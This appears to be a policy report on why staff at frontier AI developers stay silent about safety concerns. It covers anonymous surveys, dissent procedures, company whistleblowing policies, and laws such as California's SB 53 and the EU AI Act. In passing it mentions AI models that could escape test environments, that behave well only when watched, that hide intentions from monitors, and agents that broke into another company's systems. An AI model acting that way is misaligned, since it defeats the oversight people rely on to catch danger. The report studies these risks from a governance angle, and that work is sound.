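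The researchers chose at random who heard the figure, so the difference is good evidence that hearing it changed what the men chose. But more than two thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. A husband could also sign his wife up without confronting anybody, whereas an employee at an AI developer who objects to a release usually has to do so in front of her manager.

The survey could also show that worried employees are a minority, and some of them might then say less. A company should therefore commit to publishing the results before it knows what they are, or staff will assume that it hides inconvenient ones. It would also have to repeat the survey, since the effect of a single one may fade.

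### Protecting people who answer a survey

Employees may not answer an anonymous survey truthfully if they suspect that their employer can trace their answers. Randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them even if somebody does trace the answers. In one version, each employee secretly flips a coin before answering whether she would delay the release. She answers yes if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails.

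Suppose that all 1,000 employees of a company take part and 600 would delay. About 500 get heads and say yes. Of the 500 who get tails, about 300 say yes truthfully, for a total of 800. The company knows that roughly 500 of those answers came from the coin, so it subtracts them and concludes that 300 of the remaining 500 people, or 60 percent, would delay. It can't tell what any one person who said yes believes. About 75 percent of the people who said yes would delay, which is only a little above the 60 percent for the whole workforce.

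The protection makes the result less precise. With 1,000 employees, the estimate will usually be within about 4 percentage points of the truth. In a team of 20 where 12 would delay, the estimate has a 29 percent chance of being off by at least four people, so the method is unreliable for a single team. It also depends on people following the rules. If, among the 1,000 employees, 50 of those who get heads answer "no" because "yes" looks disloyal, the estimate falls from 60 to 50 percent.

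This version protects only people who say yes, because anyone who says no must have got tails and be calm. At a company where calm is the unpopular view, employees could roll a die instead. They would say yes on a one, no on a six, and tell the truth otherwise, which protects both answers. The question about colleagues' opinions doesn't need this protection, since few people would be afraid to guess what others think.

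### Reporting for people who are afraid

A survey can show that many people are worried without identifying the problem. Someone still has to describe the problem, and a detailed description can reveal who wrote it. If only five people know about a failed test, an anonymous report about it must have come from one of them. Anonymity therefore works best when someone outside the chain of command reads the report first and decides which details the managers need. That person can also judge the report more fairly than a supervisor who may have caused the problem.

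US aviation separates the people who collect reports from those who can punish. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of hazards and mistakes, including their own. They give their names so analysts can call with questions. The analysts then return the part of the form with the name on it, remove other identifying details and add accounts to a public database. If the FAA discovers a violation, it normally doesn't penalize anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days, provided it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.

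Protecting people who report their own mistakes could matter a great deal in AI testing. When a safety test runs with the wrong settings, the first person to notice may be the engineer who chose them. Whistleblowing policies are mostly for reporting what someone else did, so the engineer has no reason to use one. Under rules like the FAA's, the engineer would be safer reporting the mistake than hiding it.

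An AI version of NASA's aviation safety reporting system could collect reports from all the frontier developers and tell each of them about faults found elsewhere. It would have more trouble hiding its sources, because thousands of similar flights take off every day but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one technical detail might identify the model and the team. The collecting body could wait to publish until a second company reported a similar fault, though a dangerous fault might need a faster warning.

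### Votes and recorded dissent before a release

People who have merely misread each other may not need anonymity. In the earlier example of the Abilene paradox, four managers all wanted to wait a month, but none dared to speak first. If the chair asks all four to write down "Friday" or "wait" before anyone speaks, and then reads out the answers together, nobody has to go first. The most senior manager must also write an answer, without hinting at it beforehand.

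A pre-mortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, brings out the reasons for people's concerns. The team imagines that the release has gone badly, and each member writes down why. Because the chair has asked for faults, someone who names one doesn't look disloyal. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that the exercise lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence isn't always an improvement, since the plan may be good. A pre-mortem also doesn't show how many people want to stop the release, so the chair should hold a written vote afterward.

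Some companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a plan. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that dissent the group took to be sincere led to more original thinking than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tried. An appointed critic may still be better than none, but colleagues know that the critic will drop the argument when the meeting ends. A written vote could help the chair learn that some people have real doubts and invite them to speak.

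Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team falls between an appointed critic and a spontaneous one, because criticism is its job but its members may well believe what they write. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the team wrote its own review of Anthropic's report on whether the company's models might secretly undermine people's work. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted draft of the team's review, which would have made a serious objection harder to hide.

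The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, gives its staff a formal right to disagree. An employee who has to approve a document can refuse and explain why in writing, and her reasons stay on file with the document. If she disagrees with a position the agency has already adopted, she can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people who had no part in the decision, including one from a list she proposes, then reviews her opinion, and she can appeal the result.

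An AI company could give the same right to the people who test a model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o, testers who thought a week was too short could have attached their objection to the release decision, and executives would have had to approve the launch with it in front of them. A written answer would also help employees who think speaking up is useless, because they could see whether anyone had considered their reasons. It would help frightened employees less, because they would have to sign the objection.

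### When participation schemes reduced silence

Staff may ignore procedures like these if they think managers don't want to hear from them. Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt (2005) examined this in *Breaking the Silence Culture*, using a 1997 staff survey at a multinational company that 136,018 people in 421 units across 24 countries answered. They measured silence by how often people chose "no opinion" on 21 questions about matters such as their last appraisal and local management. The average was 14 percent.

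Silence was lower in units where staff took more part in formal activities such as quality meetings and team-building programmes. It was also lower in units with a more open climate, where staff felt they could challenge the usual way of doing things and speak frankly to their superiors.

The effect of formal involvement varied with a country's power distance, which is how far people accept an unequal distribution of power as normal. Where power distance was small, formal involvement went with less silence in both closed climates (coefficient −0.32) and open ones (−0.50). Where it was large, the coefficient was −0.29 in open climates, but in closed climates it was −0.10, too small to distinguish from zero.

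If this applies to AI companies, a formal scheme might help somewhat at an American or British developer even if managers don't welcome criticism. At a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, it might do little until managers also welcomed criticism. But frontier developers employ people from many countries, so the same scheme could work differently for two colleagues at the same company.

The study's main weakness is that it treats "no opinion" as silence, when someone who chooses that answer may not have an opinion. Huang and colleagues note that women, younger people, newer staff and those in junior jobs chose it more often, as one would expect if it measured silence. But newer and more junior people also know less about how a company works, and formal meetings may have reduced "no opinion" answers by giving staff enough information to form a view. The company also surveyed people only once,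 so the study can't rule out that managers who already listened were keener to hold meetings. The findings may also not apply to safety concerns at AI developers, because rating an appraisal is much safer than objecting to a release.

### What AI companies promise in writing

OpenAI has one of the most detailed published policies. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, allows employees, interns and contractors to report misconduct or a concern about AI safety. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator if the allegation is credible, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

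OpenAI's Compliance team handles safety concerns without a formal investigation. It consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can then take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review. There is a reason to treat safety concerns differently from misconduct, since people can disagree about a model's safety without anyone having done wrong. But a report that an engineer deliberately ignored the testing rules would be investigated as misconduct, while a report of an honest mistake that left the model equally untested would go through the review with no deadline.

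OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the company's Integrity Line, and Compliance can reply without learning who they are. Under OpenAI's policy, staff can also go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers dismissed in October, probably could not have relied on that right when he talked to METR, because METR is not a public authority. Under the same policy, unauthorised disclosure to third parties is misconduct. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in reports that the law protects.

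According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI's new policy on raising concerns at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made about the previous version. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeal process, little information about how independent Compliance is from lawyers and executives, and nothing about whether OpenAI checks that the system works. It also warned that employees may be unable to enforce a company's voluntary promise not to retaliate.

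Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could use it only to report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Reports went to the officer in charge of those rules, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not work under that officer. At least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct, and the board gets quarterly updates on all reports.

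These are real gains in independence, but an employee can report a breach only of something Anthropic has promised. The chief executive and the officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If an employee thinks the two of them followed every step and still reached a dangerous conclusion, she has no breach to report. She could take her concern to the general forum listed in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, but the anonymous channel described there is specifically for breaches.

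Anthropic reduces secrecy between teams more than a hotline could. It promises to share the full text of its regular risk reports with at least 200 employees, and almost the full text with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Someone who works on monitoring can therefore check the company's claims about her own safeguard and read about the others. Staff who see the full text can also object if the public version leaves out something important.

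Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at Google DeepMind, although Google's code of conduct lists places to take concerns and forbids retaliation. AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Meta and xAI had not published their policies either. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed seven developers' disclosures and found wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviewers.

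Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the policies of eight companies in detail, with 10 as the top mark.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
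| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5 overall, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. All eight companies scored zero for a right to appeal, so none had a documented equivalent of the nuclear regulator's procedure. The scores are from November 2025, before the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's new deadlines should raise its score for investigations.

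Whistleblowing rankings depend heavily on their criteria. Google came first in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, perhaps helped by details it gave the institute in a survey. But a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, cited in AIWI's *AI Companies*, placed Google among the bottom three. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), some developers chose the answer that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders can't check this until a developer describes such an investigation.

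### Evidence that anyone uses the channels

A company can have a good policy that its employees never use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes Meta's scores for policy quality as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement and other suppression of dissent.

AIWI distinguishes companies that only publish their whistleblowing policy from those that also publish outcomes, such as how many reports they received, what they did about them and how many of the people who made them later left the company. It found no frontier developer that published outcomes. By contrast, 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

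The closest thing to usage data from a frontier developer is one answer Anthropic gave METR in 2025. METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the company's report on sabotage by its models, or about the work the report relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or its safeguards against them. There may have been nothing to report, or staff may have raised problems in ordinary discussion. But even if 20 employees had each seen a possible breach, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of formally reporting it, there would be a 12 percent chance of no reports.

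A low number of internal reports can be a bad sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer material lawsuits. Perhaps reporting helped them fix problems early, or perhaps well-run companies both attract more reports and break fewer laws.

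METR's review also shows that asking direct questions can uncover problems that a reporting line misses. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out. Such pressure could teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error could have happened without anyone breaking a rule or keeping quiet, so a channel for reporting breaches might never have caught it.

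METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, and the company let it contact volunteers and other staff privately. Before publishing, METR managed to interview only one person, who said nothing that substantially contradicted the company. One interview reveals little about the rest of the staff. METR had also asked Anthropic to let employees read its answers, which would allow anyone who knew an answer was wrong to object.

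AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers suggest that many do not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone who has raised a concern, but this would be hard to prove if a colleague just stopped answering messages. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. If so, the company was discouraging people from learning how to use its channel. People with bad experiences may be more eager to talk to AIWI, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such problems are.

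People who go public have usually raised their concerns inside their company first. AIWI found this in all six cases where it could name the whistleblower. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel without success before approaching the media or legislators. These cases are a biased sample, because employees whose managers fixed the problem would have had no reason to go public.

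Employees may also have good reason to hesitate before reporting internally. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, while 95 percent of retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the figures cover different groups, so the real ratio could be quite different. Someone who goes straight to a regulator may also be safer because her employer never learns her name.

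AIWI's survey of staff at six AI companies could improve this evidence, but the survey is still open and no results have been published. AIWI asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies could answer, to screen out impostors. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI will not rank the companies. Those choices should encourage frightened people to take part, though they will make it harder to tell whether a particular company's channel works.

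A company could test its reporting channel by having an outside auditor submit invented reports, with only a board member aware of the test. The auditor would check who received the reports, how long a reply took and whether anyone tried to identify the sender. This would not show whether staff trust the company to handle reports. To learn that, the company would have to ask in an anonymous survey how many people had a serious concern in the past year and how many of them used the channel. Two reports from three people with concerns would be encouraging, while two from 200 would suggest that most had taken their concerns elsewhere or kept them to themselves.

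## Legal protection and outside channels

An employee who doesn't trust her company's reporting channel may take her concern to a government instead. Whether the law protects her usually depends on whether anyone has broken a rule. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no general whistleblower law. Federal protections for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states other than New York protect only reports of lawbreaking. One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* contrasts AI workers with workers in nuclear energy and aviation, who have clear protections of their own. British law is broader and protects workers, including Google DeepMind's staff in London, who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even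 if nobody has broken a law.

Suppose Maria, who works on the monitor for an unreleased model at a company in California, believes the model could escape its test environment and attack other companies' computers. She doesn't know of any rule that anyone has broken.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. Its special protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Maria should qualify because she works on the monitor. A colleague who prepares training data and notices the same danger probably would not, nor would a contractor. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

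Maria also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

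The definition includes risks from developing a model or using it internally, so it doesn't matter that Maria's model is unreleased. The amount of harm the definition requires is a bigger obstacle. An employee who had predicted exactly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified for protection, unless she also had reason to expect far worse. Ryan Beiermeister's objection to sexual content in ChatGPT would almost certainly not have qualified.

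Maria may find it easier to report a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Breaking a safety promise can therefore break the law. If the company has publicly described the model as well contained and Maria's results contradict this, she may have a violation to report. Employees outside safety roles can also report violations, under an older section of California's labor code.

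SB 53 protects Maria if she reports the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct it. The company may not punish her for reporting it or use a contract to stop her.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. To use this channel, Maria needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any officer or director she accuses. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. The monthly updates could help employees who think reporting is futile, but a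 company could meet the requirement by writing each month that the investigation continues.

If the company dismisses Maria, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This could matter a great deal in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the company and the employee give different reasons for a dismissal. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so.

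### The EU's AI Act and the reporting tool

Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) applies the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law against retaliation, to reports of breaches of the Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that this protection became automatic only on 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported breaches relied mainly on confidentiality, though other EU law already protected some reports about matters such as product safety and privacy.

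The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, runs an online whistleblowing tool for people with a professional connection to the companies that provide these models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They should hear what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is a separate form that requires a name and contact details, so an employee who used it by mistake would not be anonymous.

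Maria could probably use the anonymous tool from California. But EU countries enforce the Directive through their own laws, which would do little for her if an American company dismissed her in San Francisco. Those laws would better protect a colleague in Paris or Dublin.

The Directive would protect even that colleague only for reporting a breach, though it defines the word broadly enough to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an inadequate response to a known danger could qualify. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Maria's model is still unreleased. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists "harmful practices" among the subjects the tool covers, so the AI Office might read a report about such a model even if the Directive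 did not protect the sender.

### The securities regulator's rule on contracts

Rule 21F-17 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Part of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts was based on this rule. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill of that name, stresses that a contract can break the rule even if it never stopped an employee from reporting. The SEC has repeatedly acted against contract terms that could discourage whistleblowers.

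However, the rule protects only communication with one agency about securities violations. Maria could use it if she thought her company had misled investors about the model, but a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and other federal bills

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would help Maria more directly. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might allow someone to steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten 50 people, and a reasonable belief would be enough. They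 could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with authority to act, among others.

The phrase about failing to respond appropriately could still cause problems. Gitau and colleagues argue that it would force whistleblowers to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. Maria may also have no failure to report when she first reports a danger to her manager, because if she does so as soon as she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

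The bill remains a proposal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the protections' best chance of reaching a vote.

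A draft federal bill could leave Californian staff worse off in some respects. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a broad bill that includes whistleblower protections but could also override state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful overall because it would override so much state law. Californian employees might gain federal protection but lose the state duties on developers that make a broken safety promise reportable.

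Three later bills, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them without mentioning protection for whistleblowers. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention it either. The bills may contain such protection in their detailed provisions, but their supporters are not promoting it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told senators that whistleblower protections deserved attention, but left them out of their minimum demands.

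The SAFE AI Act could still help Maria indirectly. It would require models to meet government safety standards, so existing laws that protect people who report violations would cover more dangers. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. A conversation with one of them could count as a report to a federal authority under SB 53, while the same conversation with METR would not.

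### Whom Maria may tell

The table assumes that Maria's job and concern meet each law's conditions. The Directive applies only if she works in the EU and suspects a breach of the AI Act, and the SEC rule applies only if she suspects a securities violation.

| Listener | SB 53 | EU Directive | SEC rule | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected as an internal report | Not covered | Protected |
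| A colleague with no authority to act | Not covered | Not a report, but a colleague who helps her report has protection | Not covered | Not covered |
| Government | Attorney general or a federal authority | AI Office or national authorities | SEC only | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| A journalist | Not covered | Protected only under strict conditions | Not covered | Not covered |
| An outside safety group | Not covered | Uncertain | Not covered | Not covered |

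Maria may legally discuss her fears with anyone if she reveals nothing confidential and breaks no company rule, even when these laws do not cover what she says, but they would not help her if the company punished her for it. Other US labor law protects most employees below management when they discuss pay and working conditions with each other. A model's danger to the public is not obviously a working condition, so she should not count on this protection when she compares test results with a colleague.

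The Directive protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. It also protects them if reporting to the authorities would probably bring retaliation or achieve nothing. Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill.

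Most of the people who might be able to tell Maria whether she is right are in the table's unprotected rows. The nonprofit AIWI tries to help through its Third Opinion service, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose, without revealing confidential information. That restriction limits what the experts can tell Maria, since her evidence may consist of confidential test results. AIWI also connects insiders with specialist lawyers, who often work for free, offers grants for whistleblowers' defence, and gives advice on digital privacy.

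Maria would be sensible to see a lawyer before reporting, because trade-secret law has the same gap as whistleblower law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A lawyer might notice, where Maria might not, that the company's published framework makes her concern a possible violation.

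### False alarms, leaked secrets and slow remedies

Protecting reports of danger as well as lawbreaking will bring in more mistaken reports. AI researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, and an official may be unable to tell a sound warning from a confused one. But a confidential false alarm does much less harm than a public one. Suppose only one report in 50 concerns a real danger and each report costs $20,000 to check. Finding one real danger would cost $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage at which SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic. This estimate leaves out the cost of delaying a safe model, and it holds only if the regulator has staff who can judge the evidence.

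Companies also have reason to fear that reports will expose their secrets. SB 53 reduces this risk by restricting who may receive a report and by exempting reports from public-records requests. The attorney general must also strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other officials. Secrets are harder to safeguard if the law also protects employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues' proposed conditions exclude classified information, but a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon may not be classified. An employee could also sincerely but wrongly believe that every official channel was useless. A narrower rule could protect public warnings that a danger exists without protecting disclosure of the technical details.

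Delay is the most serious weakness of the federal bill. After a dismissal, Maria would have to complain to the Labor Department and could go to court only if the department had made no final decision within 180 days. The company could release the model in the meantime. Gitau and colleagues propose temporary court orders, which SB 53 already allows, and a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The presumption would help honest whistleblowers prove their case, but it would also partly protect an employee who filed a report because she expected to be dismissed for poor work. The company could rebut the presumption with evidence that predated her report.

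Money and immigration status make delay harder to bear. A whistleblower who won under the federal bill would get her job back and twice her lost pay, but Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as pay. Suppose Maria's case takes a year, in which she would have earned a $300,000 salary and $2 million in vesting shares. Her double back pay would be $600,000 if the shares don't count as pay and $4.6 million if they do. An employee on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country long before any payment arrived, and the bill does not address this. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their complaints are pending.

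They also point out that the bill would not clearly protect researchers at independent evaluation groups, who are not employed by the developer. These researchers may see test results that few of the developer's employees see.

### Which causes of silence the law can reach

Law is best at dealing with retaliation and contracts, because a court can reverse a dismissal or refuse to enforce a clause. It can do much less to stop colleagues from shunning a whistleblower. SB 53 also gives Maria no right to see another team's findings, so she may never discover that she has something to report.

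The law cannot correct employees' mistaken beliefs about what their colleagues think, and confidential reporting may leave those beliefs intact. If 60 of a company's 100 employees each wrote secretly to the attorney general, he would know that most of the staff were worried, but each employee who wrote could still believe she was alone. SB 53 may reduce this problem slightly, because from January 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports he has reviewed. If the yearly report includes a count, worried staff will learn how many people in the industry have come forward, but probably not how many work at their own company.

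## Whether insiders can give early warning of a catastrophe

Laws such as SB 53 protect people who report danger partly because an AI company's employees are likely to be the first to see a dangerous ability or a failed test. If these employees spoke freely, governments and the public might learn of a hazard in time to prevent a catastrophe.

### From noticing a hazard to stopping it

A warning prevents harm only if five steps succeed: someone notices the hazard, understands how serious it is, and speaks up, listeners believe the warning, and someone with power acts in time. Suppose that each of the first four steps has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, but timely action has only a 20 percent chance. All five then succeed about 8 percent of the time. If every employee who understood a hazard spoke up, the figure would rise only to about 10 percent. Raising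 the chance of timely action to 80 percent would instead bring it to about 33 percent.

Danger may be getting harder for insiders to notice. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that models are getting better at telling when people are watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. If a model behaves well only in tests, staff lose much of their advantage over outsiders. Staff can also see a sign of danger and misjudge it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

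The loss of the space shuttle Challenger shows how a warning can fail even after people have noticed a danger, understood it and spoken up. On a call on the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. The rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold, and the engineers did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. NASA managers disputed the evidence because hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and none of the engineers spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

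The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' objection. A rule that attached written dissent to the launch decision, like the one at the US nuclear regulator, might have alerted them to it. But the evidence was debatable, and the engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Going to the press would hardly have helped, because the launch was less than a day away.

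### How to interpret a warning or its absence

Outsiders who can't see a company's test results have to judge the danger partly by what its staff say. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models contain a hidden hazard, and that staff warn the public about 60 percent of the hazardous models and, mistakenly, about 30 percent of the safe ones. Then 60 hazardous models and 270 safe ones draw warnings, so a model that draws a warning has an 18 percent chance of being hazardous. Of the 670 models that draw no warning, 40, or 6 percent, are hazardous.

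If better protection raises the chance of a warning about a hazardous model to 90 percent, a warning means a 25 percent chance of a hazard, and no warning means a 1.6 percent chance. The first figure has risen by less than half, while the second has fallen by almost three quarters. Protecting speech is therefore useful even when nobody speaks up, because the absence of a warning gives outsiders more reason to be reassured.

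| Situation | Chance of a warning if there is a hazard | Chance of a warning if there is none | Chance of a hazard after a warning | Chance of a hazard if staff are quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| Strong protection | 90% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| Strong protection that also brings more false alarms | 90% | 45% | 18% | 2% |
| Strong protection, but staff often miss the hazard | 70% | 30% | 21% | 4.5% |
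| Staff warn about nearly every model | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5% |

Stronger protection would probably encourage mistaken warnings too. If they became 50% more common, a warning would be no better evidence of danger than it was under weak protection, but silence would still be much more reassuring. The gain is smaller if staff often miss the hazard, because they can't report what they haven't seen. Outsiders also need to know that staff are free to speak. Until May 2024, anyone reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former employees was relying on people who had signed a secret agreement not to criticize the company.

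### What insiders disclosed, and what followed

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a company working for the US State Department, published a report based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said in private. One worried that their company, which expected to build a highly capable AI soon, could not contain it if it tried to escape the company's control. Many technical staff thought that security at frontier developers would not stop a sophisticated thief. An expert with direct knowledge of one company's practices believed the company was gaming its safety tests.

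These worries were more specific than those the public usually heard, and they came from several companies. But Gladstone did not name the people or their employers, so nobody outside could check whether a particular company had weak containment or gamed its tests. Two and a half years later, Gold and colleagues still described Congress as unwilling to restrain the companies.

The report's co-author Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that many of these employees expected to lose their influence over key decisions if they went public. An employee may therefore stay quiet because she thinks her voice inside the company matters, which is almost the opposite of thinking it futile to speak up. The people with the most influence, who may also know the most, have the most to lose by warning outsiders. They may also keep saving their influence for a more important decision and never use it.

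Jan Leike's complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 was easier for outsiders to check. The company had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to Superalignment, the team he led with Ilya Sutskever to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", as Lawfare recounts. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, lists OpenAI's failure to provide the promised computing power among that month's scandals. Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", so the public learned of the dispute only after he had given up on settling it internally.

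Leike's warning drew attention to a broken promise, but OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, so it never received the computing power he had wanted for it. The company's board formed a new safety committee later that month, with Sam Altman as a member, but by August several more safety researchers had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune.

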